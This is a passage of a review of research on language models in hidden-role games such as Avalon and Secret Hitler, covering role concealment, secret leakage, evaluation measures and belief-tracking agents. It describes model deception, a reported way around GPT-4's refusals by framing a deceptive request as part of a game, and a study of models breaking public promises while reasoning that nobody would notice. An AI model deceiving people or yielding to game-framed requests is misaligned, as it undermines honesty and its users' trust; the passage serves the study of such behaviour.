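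The review differed from the original method because the Investigator has no secret to hide. The model mainly checked that it had enough evidence, that it hadn't changed its conclusion without a reason, and that its public statement sounded like something a player would say. The comparison therefore tests reasoning and gives little evidence about whether the model leaks secrets.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the traces on four pass-or-fail criteria.

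| Criterion | ReAct passed | ReCon passed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of behaviour cite specific evidence | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Levels of suspicion match the evidence | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| Second-order beliefs appear only for strong suspects | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Statement and list of suspects fit the reasoning | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| All four | 92.5% | 84.4% |

ReAct traces averaged 3.9 out of 4 and ReCon traces 3.8, but Claude selected the ReCon trace in 63.9% of the pairs and the ReAct trace in 33.9%. In the remaining 2.2%, neither trace passed everything, and Claude corrected the better one.

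Claude's preference for ReCon came entirely from pairs in which both traces passed all four criteria. There were 791 such pairs, and the published percentages imply that Claude chose the ReCon trace in about 586 of them, or 74%. When only one trace passed all four, it was the ReAct trace in about 134 cases and the ReCon trace in about 53, so ReCon failed a criterion more often.

Saad and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the ReCon traces. ReCon may also have named the right players more often, since Claude saw the roles and broke ties in favour of the more accurate trace. They report how often the selected traces were right, but not separately for ReAct and ReCon, so the comparison can't show which method inferred roles better.

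Claude always saw the ReAct trace first, which could have influenced its choices. The two human annotators, who knew neither the roles nor the methods, judged 100 of the pairs with the order balanced. They chose ReCon 56 and 57 times, and Claude had chosen it 56 times in the same sample. These totals are so close that the order probably didn't matter much. But a split of 56 to 44 is close to even, so the annotators had at most a slight preference for ReCon.

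## Hiding a role: evil players, Merlin and the Assassin

Hiding and finding roles in Avalon takes three different skills. A model could be good at one and bad at the others, so each needs its own measure.

| Skill | What success looks like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| An evil player posing as good | Good players trust him, or at least stay unsure | What the others privately believe about him after each round, and how often they choose him for teams |
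| Merlin guiding the good side | The good side picks better teams because of him, and the Assassin still can't find him | The quality of the teams, together with how often the same Assassin finds different Merlins |
| The Assassin finding Merlin | He names Merlin more often than chance, even when Merlin has made no obvious mistake | How often different Assassins find Merlin in the same set of games |

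A measure of Merlin's play should cover both how well he hides and how much he helps his team, because a Merlin who says nothing useful and votes at random is perfectly hidden but no help.

Win rates are a poor measure of how well a model hides its role, since an evil side can win because its opponents vote badly. For example, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports that impostors' Among Us ratings, described earlier, had a correlation of only 0.22 with their skill at deception, while crew members' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at detecting impostors (1 would be a perfect correlation). Impostors' ratings correlated more strongly with survival (0.47).

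Counting lies is also a poor way to measure how well a model hides its role. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study of Among Us, finds that impostors misled others more through ambiguity than through outright lies, and became more evasive as suspicion grew. How much they used each type of deception did not reliably predict who won.

### Evil players who announced their plans

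In 2023 many models failed at a more basic level. In one AvalonBench transcript, GPT-3.5 plays the Assassin and leads the mission. It proposes a team of itself and player 1, who it says "has shown loyalty and dedication to the cause of Evil", and promises that together they will make the mission fail. The speech reveals that GPT-3.5 is on the evil side, and it also names the wrong partner. Player 1 is a Servant, and the Assassin's instructions had listed both evil players.

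In another game, a Minion proposes a team and tells the other players that it "will work towards the failure of the quest". Merlin and the Assassin both begin their replies with their player number and their role in brackets. One Servant notices and, when explaining his vote, refers to player 3 as Merlin and player 4 as the Assassin, but he concludes only that he should be sceptical of player 2's "claim" to be a Minion. The players reject the team by three votes to two. Merlin votes against it because he thinks it includes both evil players, although the Assassin isn't on it.

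The bracketed labels look more like a formatting habit than a deliberate confession. Light and colleagues introduced each model to the game by its number and role, and the models seem to have copied that format in their messages. A program could have removed the labels before the other players saw them.

In one game, Merlin leads and offers his guidance "as Merlin". The Minion calls Merlin's choice reasonable but adds that he will need to make the mission fail. The Assassin, evidently trying to hide his role, then tells the whole table that he must be careful not to reveal that he is the Assassin.

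Light and colleagues write that evil players often revealed themselves despite explicit instructions in the prompt not to. But the prompt printed in the paper only mildly discouraged this, and it also included an instruction not to pretend to be another role. Some evil players may have been following that instruction, but it can't explain why the Assassin said aloud that he wanted to stay hidden.

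Light and colleagues also give an example of what they consider good concealment. The Assassin proposes a team that includes himself, and Merlin says the proposal "seems reasonable". Light and colleagues interpret "seems" as a subtle warning to the good players. But Minions use almost the same words about proposals in two of the other transcripts, so Merlin's remark kept his role secret but gave a Servant no reason to hear a warning.

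### Why private information reaches the speech

A language model writes a statement by continuing the text it has been given. In Avalon, that text includes the model's role and private knowledge, followed by a request to discuss a team. The private facts are often the most relevant to that request. Only an instruction separates what the model may say from what it must keep secret, and the model has to apply that instruction as it writes the answer.

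Light and colleagues' discussion prompt made hiding a role harder. Players were asked to respond to the others in a single sentence, with nowhere to write private thoughts first. The Assassin's reminder to be careful would have been harmless in private notes, but anything he wrote became part of his speech.

Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why recursive contemplation improved concealment in GPT-4's comparisons. The model can write down what it knows in its private thoughts, then review its draft and remove any secret information that remains.

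### What the Assassin's hit rate measures

If Merlin announces his role, the Assassin needs no insight to find him. Suppose Merlin reveals himself in a share L of games, the Assassin always notices, and in the remaining games the Assassin guesses correctly with probability g. Then

hit rate = L + (1 − L) × g

In a five-player game, a random guess among the three good players gives g = 1/3. If Merlin reveals himself in half the games, the hit rate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. GPT-3.5 reached the same accuracy in AvalonBench when the players could talk, so an Assassin with no skill could have matched it.

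We don't know how often Merlin revealed himself in those games. But in the two sets of human games described earlier, experienced Assassins choosing among four good players found Merlin in only 18 of 38 attempts. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be much better than they were at judging subtle hints.

To separate skill at hiding a role from skill at inferring one, researchers could remove every statement in which Merlin identifies himself from a set of game records, then give the same records to several Assassins. Any above-chance accuracy in identifying Merlin would then have to come from subtler evidence.

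### Early agents that won without hiding well

Agents also revealed their roles outside AvalonBench. In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play the six-player game with prompts for summarising, analysing, planning, acting and learning from earlier games. Against simpler agents adapted from Werewolf, their agents won nine of ten games as the good side and all ten as the evil side.

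The evil agents' perfect record is little evidence that they concealed their roles well, because they won with frequent sabotage. They played a fail in 84.0% of their mission votes, compared with 36.5% for the simpler agents. The software also counted any unclear mission vote as a fail, which may have inflated the 84.0% figure.

Lan and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify what players said about their own identity in the first round. Players often revealed their roles, especially on the good side. Morgana assumed a false identity in 10% of cases and the Assassin in 15%, which would be two and three games if the rates cover all 20. Lan and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous and say that the initial strategy did not explicitly instruct players to do it. But the strategy they print for Morgana includes the instruction to "always pretend to be a loyal servant", which Morgana rarely followed.

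Merlin and Percival also shared too much of what they knew in the first round. Merlin often confronted the two evil players, while Servants tended to avoid confrontation because they did not know anyone else's role. An attentive Assassin could have identified Merlin from that difference alone.

### GPT-5.1 in repeated games

By 2026 the models were much better at keeping their roles out of their speeches. Ellawela had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon to see what happens when the same players meet repeatedly.

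| Games | Players | Memory of earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Low, medium and high, six games each |

The players had fixed names, such as Alice and Bob, and drew new roles for each game. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote a short assessment of their own play and a comment on each of the others. At the start of the next game, each player received its last three self-assessments and all the comments it had collected about the others.

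The players soon began to use these notes. In the third of the 50 games, Bob suggested sending Alice and Diana on the first mission because both tended to play "pretty straightforwardly early". Ellawela found 105 remarks in which players cited past behaviour to support a position. Some players later warned against this. In game 35, Bob pointed out that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

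To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the comments from the first 20 games. Alice (76) and Diana (63) had the most, and Bob (42) and Eve (29) had the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana filled 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve filled. The gap was still 38% after Ellawela excluded the times when leaders chose themselves.

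This is some evidence that reputation affected whom players trusted, but roles could explain part of it. Merlin knows who is good and tries to get those players onto teams, so if Alice and Diana drew good roles more often in the later games, they would have gone on more missions whatever their reputations. Ellawela doesn't break the comparison down by role. For studying concealment, it would be most useful to compare evil players with good reputations to evil players with bad ones.

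The comments also varied with the player's role. They described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. For Alice the counts were 28 and one. Ellawela interprets this as players learning to recognise how the same person behaves on each side. But the writers already knew everyone's role, which may have affected whether they saw the same cautious remark as honest or cunning. Comments written before the roles were revealed would better test whether the evil players had fooled anyone.

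Memory may have made hiding harder for evil players, who won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 matched games without it. The difference could be chance, especially since games that share a memory are not independent.

### Waiting before sabotage

Human players use the term "sleeper agent" for an evil player who lets early missions succeed. In the last set of games, Ellawela tested whether GPT-5.1 used this strategy more often when it had more time to think. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy of the Assassin's guesses and the number of guesses at each level, which was three or four.

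| Reasoning effort | Average time per decision | Games in which evil players passed early missions | Games in which the good side completed three missions | Correct guesses by the Assassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 | 3 or 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 or 4 of 4 |

Six games at each level is a very small sample. Ellawela adds that evil players waited in 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort (36%). The other datasets should contain only 70 such games, so the 76 probably include the six in the table. Either way, evil players waited much more often at medium or high effort, in nine of 12 games (75%), and the difference is probably not due to chance.

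But waiting didn't clearly help the evil side win missions. The good side completed three missions about as often at medium and high effort as at low effort. Counting the Assassin's guesses, the evil side won five games at low effort, five at medium and six at high. More reasoning changed how evil players behaved, but these games don't show that it made them more successful at deceiving others.

The Assassin's accuracy seems to rise with effort, but there are too few guesses to be sure. Every player in a game used the same effort, so a real improvement could come from a more perceptive Assassin or from a Merlin who revealed his role by trying harder to help.

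Merlin fared differently in the larger set of 60 games with memory. The results for each group size imply that 25 of these games reached the final guess and that the Assassin found Merlin in five of them. Random guessing would have found him in about six. But in GPT-3.5's self-play games, the Assassin was right 21 times out of 31.

GPT-5.1 wasn't giving Merlin's role away the way GPT-3.5 had. But the evil side won the other 35 games by failing missions, so Merlin may have stayed hidden partly by offering too little help. To check this, we would need to compare how often the good side chose teams without evil players in games with and without Merlin.

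### AI agents playing evil against people

In all of these games, models were hiding from other models, which may miss clues that people would notice. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes an experiment in which people played Avalon online with language-model agents. The experiment randomly assigned each game to one of three conditions, which differed in the number of AI agents on the evil side.

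Evil teams that included AI agents did far worse than all-human evil teams, and those that paired an AI agent with a person did especially badly. The study set out to test persuasion, so the result suggests that the agents struggled to win human opponents' trust even when the game rewarded deception.

Evil teams that paired a person with an AI agent did poorly, and replacing the person with a second AI agent didn't make the results worse. This suggests that lying badly was only part of the problem, since a second bad liar should have hurt the team. Evil players also have to coordinate without talking privately, for example on which of them will sabotage a mission, and a person and a model may have different habits. A person may also lose the other players' trust by defending a partner whose statements have already made them suspicious.

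Participants could also have identified evil players by recognising AI agents from their writing or the speed of their replies, if AI agents played only evil roles and the participants knew or guessed this. Putting AI agents on both sides would remove that clue.

### Giving a hint without giving away the secret

Merlin must help some listeners without informing others. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) isolates this problem in a word game. A model sees a category, up to 12 words that belong to it, and one secret word from the list. It then writes a message of at most five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick out that message from among five decoys, while an adversary tries to guess the secret from the message. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message because it reminds an informed ally of a magician's hat without making the answer obvious.

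Let a be the probability that the ally gives to the right message and c the probability that the adversary gives to the secret word, out of n words. The scores are

utility = (a − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

leakage = (c − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Utility and leakage both range from zero, at chance level, to one, which is the best score for utility and the worst for leakage. Avsian and Heck count anything below chance as zero. Three language models took turns playing both listeners. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 to 100.

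| Speaker | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| A synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with chain of thought | 84.1 | 67.8 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

People did much better than every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored below a method that just gave a synonym for the category. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason first made its messages more useful but more revealing, so its overall score hardly changed.

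Revising the message did not reliably help either. Avsian and Heck had the models write a message and then rewrite it to be less direct. This reduced Gemma's leakage from 59 to 26 and raised its score to 40.8, but GPT-5.4's leakage rose to 68.

These results don't prove that the same models would play Merlin poorly, because the word game distributes knowledge in almost the opposite way to Avalon. In the word game, the ally knows the secret and the adversary doesn't, whereas in Avalon the Assassin knows who is evil and the Servants don't. The word game tests control over how much a message reveals, but a good Merlin must also make his hints look like deductions from the public record.

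### Two measures that disagree in Secret Hitler

In the five-player version of Secret Hitler, a hidden-role game, three liberals play against a fascist and Hitler. The players elect governments that enact policies from a shuffled deck. The fascist side can win by enacting enough fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared win rates with the deception retention rate, a direct measure of concealment.

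After each round, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads what a player on the fascist side has said and done and guesses his role. The player gets one point if the guess is "liberal" or "unknown", half a point if it confuses the fascist with Hitler, and no points if it is right. His retention rate is his average score across the rounds. If the guesses about a fascist over four rounds are "unknown", "liberal", "Hitler" and "fascist", his rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 62.5%.

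The two measures rank the models differently. R1 Distill 70B, a model trained for reasoning, had the highest win rates in both hidden roles, 59.3% as the fascist and 97.0% as Hitler. But the reasoning models were worse at keeping their roles hidden than models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, hid its roles as well as or better than some of the larger ones, although it won only 24.1% of its games as the fascist.

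This is partly because the reasoning models sometimes leaked their private reasoning into the public chat. In some cases the software cut off a long chain of thought before the model marked its end, and the unfinished text became a public statement. This resembles the leaks of 2023, but it is partly a software fault. Fixing it could improve a model's concealment score without making the model better at deception.

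These leaks probably led to few losses for the reasoning models, because the other four players were scripted bots that judged others by actions such as the policies they enacted. As in AvalonBench, a model could reveal its role in conversation and still win.

The retention rate gives full credit for "unknown", so a player who says very little can score well without persuading anyone that he is a liberal. Llama 3.3 70B also judged its own statements along with those of other models, which could have affected the ranking. But unlike the win rate against these bots, the retention rate measures what a reader of the conversation would believe.

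Bauer attributes the models' high win rates as Hitler to how readily they behave like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which is the best strategy for that role. The models did worse as the fascist, who has to manipulate others more actively. In Avalon, an evil player who keeps quiet and lets a mission succeed only needs to seem agreeable. After a mission fails, he may need to manipulate a good player into suspecting someone else.

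### Willingness and ability

A model that plays an evil role badly may be unable to deceive or reluctant to do it. Bauer suggests that training models to be honest and cooperative conflicts with the deception these roles require. This may partly explain the poor play, but reluctance to help evil can't explain why GPT-3.5 also revealed the role of Merlin, who is on the good side. The Assassin who told everyone that he had to stay hidden also seems to have been willing to deceive.

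Wang and colleagues observed in 2023 that GPT-4 refused to write deceptive text when asked directly, but wrote a deceptive message based on the same reasoning when the request was part of a game of Avalon. They call this a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training, and argue that the training had taught GPT-4 to avoid certain content but not to reject the reasoning behind it. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have been imitating evil players described in its training data.

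A less worrying explanation is that a model may be making a sensible distinction when it bluffs in a game but refuses to help deceive someone outside it. Everyone who plays Avalon has agreed to the possibility of being lied to, as people do when they play poker. Wang and colleagues' example is still a warning that someone could disguise a harmful request as a game. It also shows that a refusal is weak evidence that a model can't deceive.

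Deception in Avalon is weak evidence of whether a model would deceive people on its own initiative, because the researchers give an evil player its goal and the rules allow lying. Ellawela went further and reminded evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". A model that does this well shows some ability to deceive, but it is also following instructions.

The method a model chooses can be more informative. Ellawela told evil players to pass or fail missions "strategically", and GPT-5.1 chose to let early missions succeed without being told to. It may have recalled this strategy from discussions of Avalon in its training data, and it was still pursuing a goal that Ellawela had assigned.

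Experiments without assigned evil roles come closer to testing unprompted deception. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models publicly announced an action and could then take a different one. The study collected 20,428 broken promises, and a judge read the model's reasoning in each case to rate how aware it was of breaking its promise. The scale runs from never mentioning the announcement, through calling the change a lie or betrayal, to reasoning that nobody would see it.

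A model can mislead others simply by forgetting what it promised, so a false statement from an evil player in Avalon could be a plan or a mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that the player's private thoughts can reveal which it is, and describe a Morgana who leaves her ally off a team to win the good side's trust. They found that such thoughts generally matched the player's interests, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the thoughts were genuine. A more direct check would be to change something the thoughts depend on, such as who Morgana's ally is, and see whether her choice of team changes too.

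## Keeping track of beliefs in a separate program

Several of the mistakes described so far came from losing track of information. One model playing Percival mixed up its two Merlin candidates, and others did worse as the record of the game grew longer. Some researchers therefore use the language model to read and write messages, and a separate program to track the probabilities of each player's role. The program keeps failed missions in its calculations, and researchers can read its probabilities directly instead of guessing them from its votes.

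### Updating on one failed mission

In the earlier AvalonBench example, player 3 is a Servant and the mission of players 1 and 2 returns one fail. The scripted Servant treats the five remaining evil pairs as equally likely, but Bayes' rule also weights each pair by how likely it was to produce exactly one fail. Suppose each evil player on a mission plays a fail with probability 0.8, independently of the other.

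| Evil pair | Probability before | Chance of exactly one fail | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

All six pairs start equally likely, so the last column is each pair's chance of one fail divided by 3.52, the sum of those chances.

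Adding up the probabilities of the pairs gives players 1 and 2 a 55% chance each of being evil, and players 4 and 5 a 45% chance each. The team of 3, 4 and 5 has only a 9% chance of being clean, even though its members are individually the least likely to be evil. It is clean only if 1 and 2 are both evil, and two evil players who each sabotage 80% of the time would usually have played two fails. Treating the sides of players 4 and 5 as independent would wrongly put the team's chance at about 30%. The team of 1, 3 and 4 has a better chance of being clean, 23%, even though it includes one of the two main suspects.

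The answer changes if the evil players coordinate. Suppose two evil players on the same team always arrange for exactly one fail, while an evil player alone still plays a fail 80% of the time. The probability that 1 and 2 are the evil pair then rises to 24%, and the probability of each of the other four pairs falls to 19%, which makes 3, 4 and 5 the best team. In AvalonBench the scripted evil players produce exactly one fail whether one or both of them are on the team, so the scripted Servant is right to treat the five pairs as equally likely. In general, the outsiders are the better choice whenever an evil pair on the same team is more likely to produce exactly one fail than an evil player alone. This condition also holds when evil players act independently and sabotage less than half the time.

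### The graph in GRAIL

Small language models can fail at much easier versions of this problem. Rahimirad and colleagues describe a five-player game in which Alice and Bob fail a mission, and then Carol and Dave fail another. Each team must contain one of the two evil players, so Eve is good. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 missed this, and one answer printed in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil. Larger models solved the puzzle but had more trouble with longer games.

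Rahimirad and colleagues call their own agent GRAIL, short for Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language. They first described it in 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player game with no Merlin or Assassin.

Its beliefs come from a factor graph, a network that links unknown and known quantities through rules. The unknowns are which side each of the six players is on. The known quantities are the approved team for each mission, the votes on that team, and whether the mission succeeded. One rule allows only combinations with exactly two evil players. Each player also has a rule that gives the chance that the player is evil, given the record.

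A small neural network supplies those chances, so GRAIL doesn't need an assumed sabotage rate like the 0.8 above. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 online games without their chat, although a later check showed that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. Some came from AvalonLogs, an online collection whose games include Merlin, so at least one good player voted with full knowledge of who was evil. The network may therefore give votes more weight than it should in a game without Merlin.

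The graph also ignores rejected teams and the votes on them, and it doesn't distinguish one fail from two. In the worked example, a Servant who learned only that the mission had failed would put the pair 1 and 2 at 23% and each of the others at 19%, and would choose the wrong team. The other agents' prompts also list only success or failure, so the missing fail count didn't put GRAIL at a disadvantage.

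GRAIL judges whether a player is evil by comparing the most likely assignment of players to sides in which that player is evil with the most likely one in which the player is good. It does this with max-product belief propagation, an algorithm that passes numbers between the rules and the unknowns until the numbers stop changing. GRAIL always approves the first team, because there is no evidence yet. After that, it votes for a team only if it rates every member as more likely good than evil.

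With ordinary probabilities, this voting rule could approve a team that probably has an evil member. In the worked example, players 4 and 5 are each only 45% likely to be evil, so the rule would approve the team of 3, 4 and 5 despite a 91% chance that at least one of them is evil. Comparing whole combinations avoids this mistake because a player is rated good only if he is good in the single most likely combination. In the example, four combinations tie as the most likely, so all four suspects are rated at exactly 50% and the rule would reject every team.

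### What the language model adds

The graph can't read, so the language model tells it whether the latest messages make a player more suspicious. For each player, the model sees the chat and the current belief, and answers "increase", "decrease" or "same". GRAIL then runs the calculation again from a new starting probability that the player is evil:

- increase: 0.5 + β
- decrease: 0.5 − β
- same: 0.5

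The number β sets how much the talk counts. It starts near zero and grows during the game, so early talk doesn't outweigh the record. Language models often handle numbers badly, so Rahimirad and colleagues didn't have the model give probabilities itself.

Larger models gave better advice. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 0.47, the middle one 0.60 and the largest 0.73, when "increase" was counted as a judgment that a player was evil. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore gave smaller models a smaller β. In long games against other agents, GRAIL reached confident and accurate beliefs by the third round with the model's advice, and by the fourth or fifth without it.

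The model also writes GRAIL's public messages, with the graph's beliefs in its prompt, but the messages can still be false when those beliefs are good. GPT-4.1 checked messages against the record and found false claims about the game in 9% of those GRAIL wrote with the largest Llama, and in 20% of those from the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. In one example, a player distrusts Jane because the last mission failed with her on it, but she hadn't been on it.

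*An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (2025) adds a bot called Avalocution to DeepRole, the program that Serrino and colleagues built to play without conversation. Avalocution turns DeepRole's internal knowledge into messages for human players, but it doesn't pass what they say back to DeepRole.

### Games against other agents

GRAIL, using GPT-4.1 for language, won 41 of 60 games against evil sides played by ReCon, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 won 39 against the same opponents. GRAIL generated about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

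ReCon also used GPT-4.1 but won only 18 games, so GRAIL's lead over it can't come from a better language model. Rahimirad and colleagues replaced the four ReCon players on the good side with GRAIL one at a time. Against o4-mini, the good side won 25% of its games with zero or one GRAIL players, 65% with two, and 90% with three or four. Part of this increase may come from the voting rules. A team needs four votes, so three GRAIL players who agree can block any team, even if the fourth good player sides with both evil ones.

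The most useful experiment tested the agent's parts separately. In the table, "model alone" means that Llama 3.1 made every decision. In the other columns, the agent used GRAIL's fixed voting rule, with beliefs from a different source in each column. Each entry is the percentage of games won out of 40.

| Size of Llama 3.1 | Model alone | Model's judgement, fixed votes | Graph only, fixed votes | Full GRAIL |
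|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 10 | 42 | 60 | 98 |
| 70 billion | 35 | 18 | 60 | 72 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 2 | 62 | 78 |

These numbers come from a chart. The paper's text gives 75% for the graph alone with the smallest model, and Rahimirad and colleagues don't explain why the chart and text differ.

The graph made even the smallest model competitive, because the model no longer had to do most of the reasoning. The largest model did surprisingly badly on its own. Rahimirad and colleagues read its messages and found that it tended to go along with evil players who asked to join the team. A fixed voting rule prevents this politeness, which may be why the largest model won 42% of its games with the rule and only 10% without it.

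### Fifteen games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL against people, mostly novices. They recruited 44 college students for 15 sessions, usually three per session. Two students played evil, and the third played good alongside three AI agents. Every group played one game with GRAIL agents and one with o4-mini agents, and the order alternated between sessions.

The students didn't know that AI agents were playing. Two groups played at the same time in one computer lab, so each student could see five other people and assume they were the other players. The software also split the agents' messages into sentences and waited five to seven seconds between them to imitate typing. Some students still noticed that they were talking to machines.

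The good side won 10 of its 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of its 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Using a Bayesian analysis, Rahimirad and colleagues also estimated a 96.7% probability that GRAIL is better.

GRAIL's developers describe it as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. Its 67% win rate is impressive for an agent that needs so little computation, but it comes from 15 games and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The study had no games with four people on the good side, so we don't know how often ordinary players would have beaten the same opponents, or how much of GRAIL's win rate reflects the balance of the game. One of the four players on the good side was a person, although this was also true in the games with o4-mini.

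After each game, the students rated the good players from 1 to 5 on how much they contributed and how helpful their comments were. Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL scored significantly higher than o4-mini on both. The students also rated its comments significantly more helpful than those of the human teammates (p = 0.035), but its higher score for contribution could be due to chance.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because only evil players rated the human teammate, while both sides rated the agents. Evil players gave GRAIL an average of 3.88 for helpfulness and people 3.57, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The students also rated everyone after they knew the result, so GRAIL's ratings were probably somewhat higher because it had won.

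GRAIL separated good players from evil ones less confidently in games against people than in games against other agents, and Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deceiving than agents are. The language model's reading of the chat also mattered more against people. But GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, and when several copies played in the same game, they tended to repeat each other.

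This design suits the version of Avalon without special roles. GRAIL votes exactly according to its beliefs, which is safe in a game with no Assassin. If it played Merlin, those votes would soon reveal its role. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that playing Merlin would require second-order beliefs (beliefs about what other players believe), which the graph doesn't represent.

### Turning claims into constraints

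Xu and colleagues' solver, CSP4SDG, works with exact roles and needs no training games. Its name refers to constraint satisfaction, the search for combinations that obey a set of rules. The language model GPT-4.1-mini first turns each mission's talk and events into four kinds of entry.

| Kind of entry | Example | Effect on the possible combinations of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The Assassin kills Merlin | Removes all combinations that don't fit |
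| Phenomenon | A team plays one fail | Removes combinations with no evil player on the team |
| Assertion | "I am Percival" | Multiplies the score of combinations in which it is true |
| Hypothesis | A mild suspicion, or a vote for a team | Adds a little to the score of combinations in which it is true |

Each combination that survives the first two kinds gets a score:

score = 10,000ᵏ × (1 + h)

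Here k is the number of assertions that are true in the combination, and h is the total weight of the hypotheses that fit it. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the probabilities. In the main version, a hypothesis gets more weight the more it would narrow down the possible roles. This weight measures how informative a remark would be if true, not how likely it is to be true.

The solver makes no assumption about how often evil players sabotage. In the worked example, it would leave the five remaining pairs equally likely, as the scripted Servant does.

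The scoring gives assertions a lot of weight, whoever makes them. Suppose a two-person mission fails and its members accuse each other, and nobody makes any other definite claims in the game. Both accusations are true only if both players are evil, so that combination scores about 10,000 times as high as one in which only one accusation is true. The solver would be almost certain that both are evil, even though an innocent player would accuse a guilty partner in this situation. Xu and colleagues prove that their scoring gives nearly the same answer as strict logic when all assertions are truthful, but Avalon players often have reason to lie.

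### Results on records of Avalon games

As described earlier, the players' claims raised the solver's score only slightly from an outsider's position. The next table shows its scores from a player's position, on the human games that Stepputtis and colleagues recorded. The score is the average probability, in percent, given to each player's exact role, including that player's own. The second column shows what a player would score by spreading probability evenly over every deal of roles that fits his private knowledge.

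| Viewpoint | Private knowledge only | Solver, hard evidence | Solver, all evidence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini shown the solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 33 | 56 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| Percival | 61 | 69 | 76 | 16 | 48 |
| Merlin | 61 | 63 | 65 | 20 | 42 |
| Assassin | 58 | 59 | 61 | 13 | 44 |

Most of the solver's score comes from what the player already knew from their role. Among the three informed roles, Percival gained the most from the record and the talk, while Merlin and the Assassin gained only three or four points. The Servant's jump from 33% to 56% is hard to believe, because the same hard evidence barely helped an outsider. Perhaps the solver knew who both Servants were, which would give it 50% before the game began. On six-player games from AvalonLogs, the solver scored only 39% from a Servant's position using hard evidence.

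GPT-4o-mini's scores are so low that they provide little evidence about its skill at inference. An Assassin who repeated the two roles he knows would score at least 33%, but the model scored 13%. Xu and colleagues' outline of the prompt includes the viewer's role but not whom that role can identify, so the model may have lacked the solver's information. Missing information can't fully explain the low scores, though, because the model still scored only 14% from an outsider's position, where nobody has private knowledge. That is about half the rate that Xu and colleagues give for random guessing. Larger models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored 15% or 16%.

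Showing the model the solver's answer helped less than it should have. From every viewpoint, the model could have matched the solver's score by copying that answer, but it changed the answer for the worse. In games without chat, it scored within about a point of what the solver got from hard evidence. Xu and colleagues suggest that the conversation distracts the model even when it has accurate probabilities.

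They also looked separately at the games in which a good player made a false claim about a role, usually Merlin pretending to be Percival. Using all its evidence, the solver scored lower in these games from an outsider's position (28%, compared with 34% in the others) and from a Servant's (56% compared with 60%), but higher from Percival's (79% compared with 76%). This would make sense, because an outsider's solver gives Merlin's lie the same huge weight as a true claim, while Percival knows his own role and can dismiss the lie at once. But there were only two such games, so something else about them could explain the differences, and evil players could lie in the other games as well.

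### Better beliefs or better votes

GRAIL took over both the model's beliefs and its votes, so its success could come from either change or both. The experiment with Llama partly separates them. With the voting rule fixed, replacing the model's judgement with the full system raised the win rate by 54 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model's size, so wrong beliefs did hold these models back. Adding the voting rule to the model's own judgement raised the largest model's win rate by 32 points but didn't clearly help the other two.

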